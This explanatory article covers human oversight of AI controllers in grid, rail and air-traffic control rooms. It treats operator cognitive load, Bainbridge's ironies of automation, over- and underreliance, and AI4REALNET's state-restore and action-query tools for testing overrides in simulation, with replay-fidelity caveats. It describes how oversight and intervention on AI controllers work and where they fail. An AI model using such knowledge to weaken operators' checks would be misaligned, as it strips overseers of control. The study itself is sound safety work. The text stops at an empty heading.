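# Interface design and operator cognitive load in human oversight of AI control systems

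## What an operator of an AI-controlled system has to do

Human oversight of an AI control system means supervising an AI controller that helps run something, such as a power grid, a railway or a computer, and stepping in when it decides badly. The controller either recommends actions or takes them itself. The operator, the person who supervises it, can accept, change or stop its actions and remains responsible for the result. Operators learn about the controller mostly through an interface of screens, alarms, explanations and requests for approval. They have less attention left for the decision when the interface is badly arranged, and they can easily approve actions without looking when it is very smooth. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were examining such problems in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production decades before present-day AI.

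### A power-grid control room

Transmission companies such as RTE in France and TenneT in the Netherlands run high-voltage networks from control rooms. A large part of the operators' job is managing congestion. Every line has a thermal limit, and when too much current flows, the metal heats and expands until protective equipment disconnects the line. Its power then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn, and a chain of these failures can cause a blackout. Operators therefore plan so that the grid stays within its limits even after the loss of any single element.

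The state of the grid is everything the simulator or program records about it at one moment: the measured flows and voltages, the output of the generators, and the position of each breaker. A repair crew under a line is part of the situation, but it is part of the state only if someone entered it. An action is anything that changes the flows. The operator can open or close breakers to reroute power, ask power stations to produce more or less, limit consumption, or draw on batteries. Some actions are temporarily unavailable, for instance because a switch needs to cool down before it can be used again. The policy is the rule, usually learned, by which an AI controller picks an action in each state. It is usually written a = π(s), where s is the state, a the action and π the policy. A simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and computes the next state.

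Most of this work is still manual. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli et al., 2025) describes grid engineers who think of a remedy, test it in a simulation, and try another if it fails, relying heavily on experience. Each remedy has a "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. Suppose protective equipment will disconnect an overloaded line at 16:30. Switching at a substation takes 5 minutes to arrange, and getting a power station to cut its output takes 20. The operator can leave the switching until 16:25 but has to call the power station by 16:10. An operator who searches through screens from 16:05 to 16:15 before deciding will be too late to use the power station and will have only the switching left.

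Railway dispatching and air traffic control share this structure. When a train runs late or a signal fails, dispatchers change speeds, routes and platforms, and on a dense network a local change affects other trains later in the day. Air traffic supervisors split and merge sectors, the blocks of airspace that individual controllers handle, as traffic and staffing change. In a joint workshop with grid, rail and air traffic organisations, Mussi and colleagues found that decisions in all three fields involve a very large set of possible actions, uncertain forecasts, conflicting goals, several people with a say, and little time. The fields differ much more in the consequences of a mistake than in how the decisions are structured.

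### Four steps of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) models oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then watch the effect of the intervention. For an operator facing a single decision by an AI controller, it is useful to divide the loop into slightly different steps: noticing that the decision needs attention, understanding it, challenging it, and intervening in time. Challenging is a separate step because an operator can understand why a controller chose an action and still not know whether another would have been better.

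Noticing trouble is a signal detection problem. The operator has to distinguish signs of trouble from harmless variation, gathering evidence until there is enough to act on. Gaube and colleagues list the cues that help: outputs that depart from the expected pattern, violations of the field's rules, valid confidence estimates, and signs that current conditions differ from those in training. A cue is useless if it arrives after the deadline for a decision or if the display hides it. The operator needs little authority for this step, mainly access to logs, live measurements and forecasts.

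To understand the decision, the operator needs the current state, the forecast, and some account of what the action should achieve. The operator also needs to know how the system works. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) says a supervisor generally has to know, among other things, a system's inputs and outputs, how its parts interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change. For operators to have this knowledge, an organisation has to give them training and the right to question the people who built the system.

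To challenge a decision, the operator has to compare it with something else the AI controller could have done. The operator therefore needs to know which actions were available in that state and have some estimate of where each would have led. A service for restoring and querying simulated states would supply this information. The operator also needs permission to put the decision on hold while checking it. Formal permission may have little effect, because productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, as Gaube and colleagues point out.

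Intervention takes the most authority. To override the AI controller by replacing its action with another, an operator must have access to the controls, know how to use them for this, be willing to answer for the override, and know which colleagues to coordinate with. The replacement must also still be possible. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it gives people the responsibility to prevent harm without the means. Manheim and Homewood use the term "veneer" of oversight for the extreme case, in which a person's job is to approve a computation already settled in advance. (They would call a real-time override "control" and keep "oversight" mostly for later review and governance, while Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" for both.) An override does not change the controller's policy. Only the developers can retrain it, so intervening also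 includes reporting recurring faults to them.

### What happens if the operator does nothing

The time available for these steps depends on what the AI controller does when nobody responds. If it only recommends actions, the grid stays as it is until a person acts, so the operator can finish checking first, and inattention causes delay. If it acts after a waiting period unless stopped, the operator has to notice, understand and challenge the action within that period. If it acts alone, the operator finds a faulty action only after it has taken effect. An override can then change what happens next, but removing the effects of the first action requires live rollback (reversal in the real system), which may not be possible.

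Human-factors researchers rank such arrangements by degree of automation. They divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, recommending a decision and executing the action. The degree rises as the machine takes over later stages and a larger part of each (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*).

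AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for grids, railways and air traffic, divides the ground in another way. Its framework, which Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, set out, has the operator and the AI draw on the same information about the network and exchange proposals and feedback through an interface. Separate functions monitor the AI's behaviour, and a regulatory officer checks decisions against agreed standards. Within that structure the framework allows three modes:

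- In *AI-assisted full human control*, the AI gathers and combines information and may suggest actions, and the operator carries out every one. GridOptions, a recommendation tool in TenneT's control room, works this way.
- In *joint human-AI decision-making*, both can observe, decide and act, so each needs to know who is doing what, and when.
- In *full AI-based control*, the operator directs ready-made autonomous functions without looking inside them. If one fails, the system has to fall back to a lower degree of automation and let the operator take detailed control.

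None of these modes exactly describes a controller that acts unless stopped, though such a controller could operate in either of the last two. The air traffic proposals that Mussi and colleagues describe range from "management by consent", where the AI acts once a person approves, to full automation, where people revise sector plans only after the system has put them into effect. On highly automated railways, supervisors work at a higher level, adjusting delay thresholds and the priorities among trains. Leyli-abadi and colleagues think no single division of labour fits every field or situation, which seems right. Their framework is a design proposal, which they illustrate by mapping GridOptions onto it. It provides terms for comparing systems but doesn't establish whether operators catch more errors in one mode than in another.

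### Effort from the problem and effort from the interface

Cognitive load is the demand a task places on a person's limited attention and working memory. Some of it comes from the problem itself. An operator choosing a remedy for an overloaded line has to weigh the forecast, the possible loss of another line, the cost of each option and its effect on neighbouring regions, however the screen is designed. The rest comes from how the operator has to find the information.

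Mussi and colleagues attribute the heavy load in all three fields to both the inherent complexity of the systems and their fragmentation. Koster's design thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), which draws on observation in TenneT's control room, describes operators who have to cross-check many scattered tools by hand. When the forecast and the live measurements differ, they search through those tools for a remedy under time pressure.

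Separate screens are tiring because the operator has to read a value on one, remember it, find the same line on another, and check that both refer to the same moment before comparing them. These steps take up working memory without improving the decision. Leyli-abadi and colleagues likewise argue that people using multiple screens and applications must set priorities and link the data themselves before they can decide anything. They propose "hypervision", a single interface that brings events together and organises them around tasks instead of alarms. Bainbridge (1983) had already argued in *Ironies of Automation* that operators should not have to page between displays for information that belongs to one decision. The control-room evidence here is descriptive and does not measure how much of the load a unified display would remove.

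An AI controller can also add to the operator's load. Bainbridge reports a study in which operators performed worse with computer aid than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. Mussi and colleagues want AI to lighten the load without taking transparency or control away from operators. Hiding the alternatives to a recommended action would make the screen less busy, but operators need those alternatives to challenge the action.

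### Situation awareness and reliance

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley called these perception, comprehension and projection in a 1988 definition, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes. In the control room, perception is seeing that a line is at 96 per cent of its limit, comprehension is realising that the wind has picked up earlier than forecast, and projection is expecting an overload within half an hour. An operator who stops at perception can report the number but will intervene too late.

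*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. A moderate association is about what one would expect, because an operator can see an overload coming and have no good remedy left, or perform well by following a sound recommendation without understanding it.

Overreliance is accepting AI decisions that are wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI decisions that are right. Older research on automation calls them misuse and disuse. As an example of overreliance, Mussi and colleagues describe an operator who trusts the AI's recommendations in an emergency and neglects the manual steps that would have relieved a congested line, letting the failure spread.

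Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. Suppose an AI controller makes 100 decisions and 95 are right. An operator who accepts them all shows no underreliance but misses all five faults. A second operator overrides ten decisions, four faulty and six sound, and replaces the faulty ones with good decisions and the sound ones with bad ones. That leaves 93 good decisions, two fewer than the machine would have made alone. But if the four faults would have blacked out a region and the six needless overrides only cost some money, the second operator did the better job. An operator's rate of agreement with the machine therefore cannot measure oversight quality, which is how well the operator catches faulty decisions, leaves sound ones alone and acts in time.

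### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in 1983 that supervising a machine gets harder as the machine improves. Writing about process plants and flight decks, she observed that designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including the rare emergencies.

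The operator comes to those emergencies badly prepared. Manual skill and knowledge of the process both fade without use. That knowledge develops only through practice with feedback, so the first generation of supervisors relies on skills from its years of manual control, which the next generation will never have acquired. An operator in active control also keeps a running picture of the process, made up of predictions and half-made decisions. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up that picture. An operator who responds to a sudden alarm has to act without it.

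Monitoring a system is not enough to keep an operator's understanding of its state current. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The classic remedy is to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

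Her deepest objection is that if engineers install a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, the person cannot verify in real time that it is deciding correctly. The person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and the engineers have already found that judgement inadequate. She called this an "impossible task" and suggested that, where people must monitor the details, the computer should decide by methods and at a pace they can follow, even if that is less efficient. Comparing the simulated results of two actions partly avoids the problem, because an operator may be able to judge an outcome without retracing the computation that led to it.

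*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) reviews Bainbridge's warnings forty years later, finds that they still apply, and adds new ones, including the difficulty people have in understanding AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies to current software agents the original irony that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare cases in which they are most needed.

Experimenters have since made the idea measurable as the "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. As the degree of automation rises, workload falls and routine performance improves, but people do worse when the automation fails. Griffiths and colleagues tested part of this with 204 students in an air traffic simulation. For half the students, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the decision to them. For the other half,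 it resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. In both groups it missed 6 of 30 conflicts. Students with the higher degree of automation took about 12 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, though the groups did not detectably differ in the share they resolved. A 12-second delay could matter very much when two aircraft are converging, but would hardly matter to a grid operator who has twenty minutes to act.

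In the same experiment, when students rated their workload above their own average, they were less likely to catch the next conflict the automation missed, although an earlier experiment with the same higher-degree automation had found no such effect. The participants were novices, and their automation failed one time in five. A controller that unreliable would not stay in use for long in a real control room, so the experiment did not test the condition that worried Bainbridge most, a machine that has worked reliably for months.

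Researchers dispute whether the lumberjack effect holds in complex real settings. In 2019, Jamieson and Skraaning reported results from a process-control simulation that they argued contradicted it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020; DOA stands for degree of automation) that weaknesses in the simulation and the measures limit what those results can show. Their reply defends the effect against one counterexample, but the evidence that it applies to control rooms still comes largely from simpler tasks.

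## How state restore and action query work

Software can help an operator challenge a decision by going back to the situation in which the AI controller made it, listing the other actions the controller could have taken, and simulating one of them. AI4REALNET has built a prototype of such software. AI4REALNET's *Agent As A Service (A3S)*, the guide to the code, covers two programs. A3S runs in the background and answers requests, and TRACE-RL is the interface on which a person makes them. (RL stands for reinforcement learning, a method in which a controller learns its policy by trial and error.)

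### What the service does

A3S runs an AI controller, which the developers call an agent, alongside a simulator. Other programs send it requests through Redis, a data store that software often uses to pass messages. The operator's screen can therefore be part of a separate program, even one on a different machine.

A state restore request returns the simulation to a recorded state so that someone can examine it or continue from there. The requesting program sends a serialised state (one converted into data that a computer can store and transmit) and a sequence of actions. A3S loads the state into the simulator, then replays the actions in order until the simulation reaches the moment the operator wants to examine.

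Saving the full state of a large network at every step would avoid the need for replay, but it can take up a lot of storage, whereas a list of actions takes very little. Replaying the actions takes computing time instead. If the simulator advances in five-minute steps and the latest saved state is from midnight, A3S has to replay 192 steps to reach 16:00. With a saved state from 15:00, it has to replay only 12.

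An action query is a request for the actions available in a state, or for the action the AI controller would choose there. For available actions, A3S returns the "action space", the set of actions the simulator accepts, which may include some that an operator would not call available. AI4REALNET's worked example uses Taxi, a small teaching problem in which a cab on a five-by-five board has to pick up and deliver a passenger. Taxi has six actions (four moves, pick up and drop off), and the simulator accepts all six everywhere, even a move into a wall, which leaves the cab where it is. A grid operator would want the list to leave out actions that would not work, such as operating a switch that is still cooling down.

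The list can also be far too long to read. If a substation has eight connections and each can go to either of two busbars (the conductors that join lines together), there are 2⁸ = 256 possible assignments, or 128 if one ignores which busbar is which. A national grid has hundreds of substations. Developers often shorten the list for the controller. AINETUS's *T2.1_deep_expert*, for example, describes a grid agent that uses expert knowledge to reduce the action space to the most relevant actions. A shorter list is also easier for the operator to read. But if the query returns only this shortened list, the operator never sees the actions that the developers removed, and one of those may be the alternative most worth testing.

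A rollout is a simulation run forward from a state for as many steps as the requesting program specifies. A3S lets the AI controller keep making decisions during those steps and returns the results, with a picture of each step if requested.

### The episode as a tree

An episode is one recorded run of the simulator. TRACE-RL draws it as a chain of blocks, one for each decision. Each block holds the action that leads to the next state. The final state has no block because the controller makes no decision there. When the operator selects a block, TRACE-RL shows a picture of the situation, the action taken, any events and the performance figures for that step.

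To test an alternative, the operator:

1. loads a recorded episode and connects TRACE-RL to a running copy of A3S;
2. selects the block with the doubtful decision;
3. clicks "Override Action", picks a replacement and sets the simulation depth, which is the number of steps to run;
4. waits for A3S to compute the new course of events, which TRACE-RL adds to the tree as a branch.

The original chain stays on screen next to the branch, so the operator can compare them without having to remember either. The override happens only in the simulation. Reversing an action in the real grid is a separate and often harder problem.

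The operator has to choose the depth carefully. AI4REALNET notes that a user cannot take further action from the end of a branch that stopped before the episode did. If an overload will develop after 50 minutes and the operator asks for six five-minute steps, the branch will end at 30 minutes and look harmless. To see the overload, the operator will have to go back to the earlier block and rerun the override with a greater depth.

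The Taxi example mainly shows that the parts connect. Its configuration file is named "taxi-v3_random", which suggests that the agent picks its actions at random. If the operator corrects one turn and the agent then acts at random for the next ten, the operator can learn very little from the branch about whether the correction was good.

Several other systems use the same basic idea. *ARE* (2025) presents a platform for testing software agents, where developers can return to a past event, edit the agent's thought or tool use, and replay the scenario from there. *WhatIf* (2026) lets users branch from any earlier moment in a simulated evacuation and compare whole runs side by side. *From Control to Foresight* (2026) moves the simulation before the decision. An agent generates several possible futures, with notes on their risks and trade-offs, and a person reviews them before approving or replacing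 the agent's next action. In TRACE-RL the operator, rather than the agent, picks the alternatives, which takes effort but allows the operator to test an option that the AI controller would never have proposed.

### The procedure in symbols

Let sₖ be the state at step k and aₖ the action taken there. Let wₖ stand for everything that affects the system but that nobody in the control room decides, such as wind, demand and equipment faults. The simulator is a function f that computes the next state:

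sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, aₖ, wₖ)

To restore the state at step t, the service starts from s₀ and applies a₀, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁ in order. It reaches the original sₜ only if the simulator also uses the original w₀, …, wₜ₋₁, including any randomly drawn wind or faults. Otherwise, the branch can mislead the operator.

In the recorded episode, the AI controller chose aₜ = π(sₜ). The operator replaces this with another action, a′, which gives a new next state:

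s′ₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, a′, wₜ)

The policy then continues for h steps. At each step k from t+1 to t+h, the controller picks an action for the new situation, and the simulator applies it:

a′ₖ = π(s′ₖ), and s′ₖ₊₁ = f(s′ₖ, a′ₖ, wₖ)

The operator now has two sequences of states that share a starting point. To compare them, the operator needs a measure M, such as the highest load on a line, the total cost or the minutes of delay. The difference is:

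D = M(s′ₜ₊₁, …, s′ₜ₊ₕ₊₁) − M(sₜ₊₁, …, sₜ₊ₕ₊₁)

Both sequences start from the same state and use the same wind, demand and faults, so any difference between them within the simulation comes from the override. That difference includes indirect effects, because the override changes the later states and the controller may therefore act differently at every later step. D therefore compares a′ with aₜ when the AI controller chooses all later actions in both sequences. A closely related quantity in reinforcement learning is the action value Q^π(s, a), the average result of taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards.

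To test a plan of several actions, the operator has to override the controller's later decisions in the new branch as well as the first. Overriding only the first is not a fair test, since the controller will choose the later actions and may even undo the first.

When an operator reviews a past decision, the simulator can use the wind that actually blew. For a decision that is still open, wₖ can only be a forecast, and someone must first enter the control room's current measurements into the simulator. AI4REALNET's guide starts from a saved episode, so the procedure as it stands suits training and later review better than decisions with a deadline.

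### An overloaded line

In this example, which uses invented figures, a power line is at 104 per cent of its limit at 16:00. The AI controller proposes switching at a substation to reroute some of the power. The operator is instead considering cutting output by 30 MW at one power station and raising it by 30 MW at another on the far side of the line.

The simulator advances in five-minute steps, so an hour is 12 steps, made up of one for the action at 16:00 and h = 11 after it. M is the highest load on the line during those 12 steps. The simulator applies each action immediately. The last column shows what the peaks would be if the forecast were five percentage points too low.

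| Action at 16:00 | Peak load in the next hour | Margin below the limit | Peak if the forecast is 5 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 112% | none | 117% |
| AI controller's switching | 97% | 3 points | 102% |
| Operator's 30 MW change | 92% | 8 points | 97% |

The operator learns from this that they have to act and that either action would be enough if the forecast is right. The 30 MW change leaves more margin, but that doesn't make it the better choice.

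One reason is that switching costs almost nothing, while changing generation by 30 MW for an hour would cost €3,000 if the price were €100 per megawatt-hour. The operator has to decide whether five extra points of margin are worth that much, which depends on how reliable the forecast is. On a calm evening, the operator could reasonably choose switching and save the money. With a storm front approaching, a forecast error of five points may be quite likely, and an error that large would leave the line overloaded if the operator had chosen switching.

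The simulation also leaves out the time each action takes. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the switching takes 5 minutes to arrange and the power station needs 20. The simulator applied both at 16:00, but in reality the line would stay overloaded until about 16:05 with the switching and about 16:20 with the generation change. The operator has to know whether the line can stand 20 minutes above its limit, which the peaks in the table don't show.

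The table also covers only one line. Switching moves power onto other lines, and the operator has to check that none of them is close to its limit and that the grid would still survive the loss of any single element. A repair crew working under one of those lines would be a reason not to switch, even if nobody had entered the crew in the simulator.

Finally, the operator should check what the AI controller did later in each branch. If it also carried out its own switching at 16:10 in the 30 MW branch, the 92 per cent would be the result of both actions, and the generation change alone might have lowered the peak much less. The first row has the same problem. If the operator overrides only the 16:00 decision with "no action", the controller will probably do its switching at 16:05, and the peak will be much closer to 97 per cent than to 112. To find out what happens without any action, the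 operator has to override all 12 decisions or have A3S run the simulation with an agent that never acts.

### Asking for a recommendation

AI4REALNET uses a different piece of software, InteractiveAI, to get the AI controller's proposal to the operator. InteractiveAI is a platform for assistants that support people who supervise complex systems. According to IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025), the French research institute IRT SystemX developed it with Dassault Aviation, the telecoms company Orange, the railway company SNCF and RTE. AI4REALNET adopted it later.

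*Combining User Centered Design and System Engineering* (Amokrane-Ferka, Rousseaux and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops that the designers held with operators or experts from each of the four fields. The designers found that the fields used different words for the same thing. RTE called a situation that needs the operator's attention a "constraint", SNCF and Orange called it an "incident", and Dassault called it a "failure". The designers settled on "event" for all of these and "solution" for whatever resolves one. They also made it a principle that the assistant offers recommendations when the operator asks for them, and that the operator can apply one or propose something else.

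*AINETUS*, a presentation Bessa gave in February 2026, shows the screen's four main elements: a live view of the network that the operator can zoom into, a timeline of past events, notifications about risks, and AI suggestions that the operator can adopt.

AINETUS's *InteractiveAI usecase Agent API* sets out the format in which InteractiveAI asks an AI controller for a recommendation. The request must contain the use case (the field, such as power grid or railway), the context (a snapshot of the state from the simulator) and the event that prompted the request. If any of these is missing, the service returns an error message that lists the missing items. For the overloaded line, with invented contents, a request could look like this:

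```
use_case:     Powergrid
context:      16:00; line 12 at 104% of limit; breaker positions; generator output
event:        overload on line 12
```

The AI controller computes its answer and returns it in the same exchange:

```
title:        Relieve line 12
description:  Reroute power through substation North
actions:      open breaker N3; close breaker N5
```

In a recommendation request, the operator describes the current problem and gets back actions. The format has no field for an action the operator wants to try, and the controller doesn't have to return any estimate of what its actions would lead to. A restore request, followed by an override and a rollout, lets the operator supply an action and see its simulated consequences. An operator could sensibly use both, asking InteractiveAI for a proposal and then testing it in A3S against an idea of their own.

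The recommendation format standardises the outer structure of the message, but the developers in each field decide how to write the entries under "actions". Someone would have to translate an entry such as "open breaker N3" into a form the simulator accepts before A3S could run it.

Control rooms seem to have a use for combining state restore with action query. GridOptions, the tool in TenneT's control room, gives operators a set of plans for relieving congestion. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest letting operators enter their own remedies and compare them with the recommended ones. They expect this would help operators learn and stay motivated.

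### Why a standard interface might lower cognitive load

One argument for a service like A3S is that operators would have to learn only one procedure. The operator selects a decision, overrides it, sets a depth and compares the branches, whatever AI controller or simulator is behind the service. With practice this should become routine and leave more attention for the decision itself. If every tool has its own menus and way of restoring an earlier state, the operator has to recall how each one works, probably during an emergency.

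A shared format would also save developers work. Connecting five AI controllers to four different screens takes up to 20 connections, but with a shared format each program needs only one adapter, for a total of nine. Grid2Op, the power-grid simulator that AI4REALNET uses, already follows a widely used convention called Gymnasium, according to the Linux Foundation's description. Controllers use the same two commands to start and advance any simulator that follows this convention. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report to the European Commission for the year to September 2025, mentions standardised interfaces that allow "plug-and-play" connections, and simulators for all three fields: Grid2Op for power, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic.

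It is less clear how much this helps the operator. A grid operator never dispatches trains, so they gain nothing directly when the grid and railway tools work alike. The benefit depends on how many AI tools are in the same control room, and an operator with only one tool gains nothing directly from its procedure being standard.

The other argument is that the operator no longer has to simulate each action mentally. To judge the 30 MW change unaided, an operator would have to work out which lines take up the power, allow for the rising wind, remember the result, and then do the same for the switching. This demands a lot of working memory, whereas A3S would show both results on a screen.

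Grid engineers already test remedies in a simulation, as Mussi and colleagues found. A3S would mostly save them the work of finding the right moment, loading it, entering the action and lining up the results. The saving could be large where operators do all this by hand in separate tools, and quite small where they already have a good simulator.

The service also creates new work for the operator, who has to choose which decision to question and what to try instead. The number of paths grows quickly because testing three alternatives at each of four successive decisions produces 3⁴ = 81 paths. By default, A3S returns a picture of every step, so three branches of 12 steps contain 36 pictures. AI4REALNET provides a setting to limit the number. A summary of each branch, such as its peak load, would probably help more, as long as the operator can still open the steps behind it.

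### Evidence from operators

The design aims to lower cognitive load, but searches have so far found no study in which operators used A3S or TRACE-RL, though unpublished work may exist. LF Energy's *AINETUS* page, which presents the project's grid software, lists reduced cognitive load among the uses for control centres but gives no measurements. According to CORDIS, AI4REALNET had written protocols by September 2025 for testing workload, trust and user experience on InteractiveAI. The project's report contains no results from operators.

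The closest thing to evidence is the series of workshops on InteractiveAI, in which operators looked at scenarios and mock-ups, approved some of the designers' ideas and corrected others. Such workshops can show whether a function makes sense to operators, but they cannot show whether operators would catch more faulty decisions with it, or catch them sooner. Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues describe an evaluation of the final prototype with its users as the next step.

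*GOD* (Luo and Guan, 2026) describes a similar system, a control room for simulated towns whose inhabitants are language-model agents. The operator can replay a run, question the inhabitants without changing anything, or intervene by giving an instruction or announcing an event. Luo and Guan ran a more basic test, checking whether commands had the intended effect. The software recorded the right destination for 78 of 84 orders to go to a certain place. All six failures involved a gymnasium that the route-finding program could not reach.

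Their first attempt also exposed a fault: the program treated some announcements as orders to move, because the Chinese syllable it used to recognise such orders also occurs in the words for "receive" and "visit". After a repair, all 14 announcements went through correctly. Someone who looked only at the inhabitants' behaviour could easily have blamed the agents for this interface error. An operator using A3S could make the same mistake if the simulator carried out something other than the chosen override, so it would make sense to run this kind of check before any study with operators. Luo and Guan did not evaluate how usable their control room is.

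### Release status

The code for A3S and TRACE-RL is in AI4REALNET's GitHub repository "agent-as-a-service-trace-rl", but the installation instructions point to a repository owned by enliteAI, a company in the project. On 21 April 2026, the AI4REALNET repository had five commits and no releases, and the developers described it as work in progress towards a beta version due that month. CORDIS did not include the beta in the public results it listed in April, and it is unclear whether it has come out since.

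InteractiveAI has a longer history, and AI4REALNET's copy on GitHub derives from IRT SystemX's original. The recommendation format is in a separate repository, ainetus's "InteractiveAI-API", which as of May 2026 had two recorded changes and no releases. Its developers deliberately left security out of the first version and plan to add it later, along with logging. A control room could not use the service in that form, because any program able to reach it could send requests, and there would be no record to review later.

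The partners want to continue the power-grid software through a project called AINETUS after AI4REALNET ends in March 2027. AINETUS is hosted by LF Energy, the part of the Linux Foundation for open-source energy software. The partners applied in December 2025 and presented their proposal in February 2026, as the agenda in LF Energy's *Technical Advisory Council (TAC) Meeting* (2026) shows. LF Energy had accepted it by 16 June, according to Mitchell's *LF Energy adds members & projects to boost grid tools* (2026). AINETUS is in the "Sandbox" stage, which is for new projects. A project can move up to "Early Adoption" only if, among other requirements, at least two independent organisations use it in production.

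The accepted project may not include A3S. Bessa listed InteractiveAI, Grid2Op, several AI controllers, functions that warn when a controller is likely to fail, and a fast program for calculating power flows, but did not name A3S or TRACE-RL. The partners planned to combine the components on a computer at RTE in April 2026 and to publish releases in March 2026, September 2026 and March 2027.

Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes two uses that AINETUS builds on. The first is helping operators find and relieve congestion. The second is moving the assistant from simulation to a real grid, where it would have to alert the operator whenever missing data prevents it from acting alone.

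## When a simulated alternative misleads

In the overloaded-line example, the line peaked at 97 per cent with the AI controller's switching and at 92 per cent with the operator's 30 MW change. Both figures depend on the restored state, the demand the simulator assumed, its model of the grid, the length of the rollout and the controller's later decisions. An error in any of these can make the worse option look better, and the operator could not tell from the branches on the screen. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an alternative that does not produce the promised result wastes the user's effort and erodes trust. In a control room, such an alternative could also lead the operator to take a bad action that live rollback cannot reverse.

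### Asking about now and asking about then

An operator deciding whether to act wants to know what the action would do, while a reviewer looking back wants to know what a different action would have done, given what everyone saw. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, use a sports example to distinguish two similar questions. A player who passed can ask what would have happened if they had shot, which is a "what-if" query. If the player also takes into account that the attack failed, it is a "hindsight" query. Someone who has learned from their own play can answer the what-if query by recalling how often such shots go in. The hindsight query also needs a causal model, because the failure is evidence about the conditions that day.

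In the example of the overloaded line, suppose demand surges on one evening in ten and adds five percentage points to the peak whichever action the operator picks. At 16:00 nobody knows whether the surge will come, so an answer given then has to cover both cases. The switching gives a peak of 97 per cent without a surge and 102 per cent with one, while the 30 MW change gives 92 per cent without a surge and 97 per cent with one.

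Now suppose the operator accepted the switching and the line reached 102 per cent. The reviewer can infer that demand surged. If the simulation keeps that surge, the line peaks at 97 per cent with the 30 MW change, so the change would have prevented the overload. If the simulator draws new demand instead, there will usually be no surge, and the line will peak at 92. A reviewer who compares that with the recorded 102 will credit the change with a ten-point reduction, although five of those points come from the missing surge. If the line had reached 107 per cent, the surge must have added ten points, and the line would have been overloaded at 102 even with the 30 MW change.

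A hindsight answer therefore needs the same random events in both branches. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) states the general rule that an intervention may change how the simulated system behaves but must not change the random events.

The interface should label each branch with the demand it uses, either "forecast issued at 16:00" or "demand as recorded". The label also matters for judging the operator fairly, because the recorded demand shows which action would have worked, but only the 16:00 forecast can show whether the operator chose sensibly with what they knew.

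### State missing from the record

A service can restore only what someone recorded. *The Trace Is the State* (2026), which concerns teams of language-model agents, states that a re-run is exact only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. Few systems meet this condition. *Planarian* (2026) notes that tools that save a program's local state miss whatever a remote service holds, such as a database. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool for resetting and editing the work of agent teams. Its developers chose to save only a web browser's address and scroll position because they thought the browser's full internal state would probably be impossible to restore. On the grid, the record might omit the heat a line has built up over the past hour.

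Replay fidelity is how closely a re-run reproduces the original. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured it in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps for testing software agents. They re-ran the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an archive, without consulting the agent, and compared the printed output, database changes and test results with the originals. With the original settings, 42 of the 71 runs matched on all three. When they also reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 matched.

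Most of the 29 mismatches under the original settings were harmless. In 25 runs the first difference was in the text about when a login expires, and 24 of those still ended with the right database changes and test results. The other run did not finish. The remaining four mismatches are more worrying for an operator. Someone watching the screen would have accepted them because their printed output and test results matched the originals, but the phone app's database had different contents.

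In one other case, two replays passed every check and had matching database contents. Liu and Lu then requested a password reset in both. The visible responses were identical, but the apps stored different data because their random number generators had reached different positions. In another test on the same case, a program logged out and then tried to add a playlist using an earlier login. This worked in one replay but was refused in the other, where the two logins happened to be identical and logging out had cancelled both.

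The most useful check is to restore the state, replay the original action and see whether the result matches the recorded one. The service should do this before the operator tries anything else, then show which quantities it compared and where they differed. If they had seen only "failed", Liu and Lu's users would have discarded 24 valid replays because of how an expiry time was worded.

Checking the starting point can also expose software faults. A Grid2Op user, marota (2024), reported that after a redispatch (a change in the output of power stations), later simulations of the current moment used the wrong output figures. An operator who had just made the 30 MW change would have been testing the next action on the wrong grid state. Simulating "no action, zero minutes ahead" and comparing the result with the live measurements would have revealed the fault.

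Neither check detects missing state that affects only the alternative. For example, if the original action never used switch N7, replaying it cannot show that N7 was still cooling down. The interface should therefore list what the record is known to omit, and the operator has to check those items by other means.

### Random events that differ on replay

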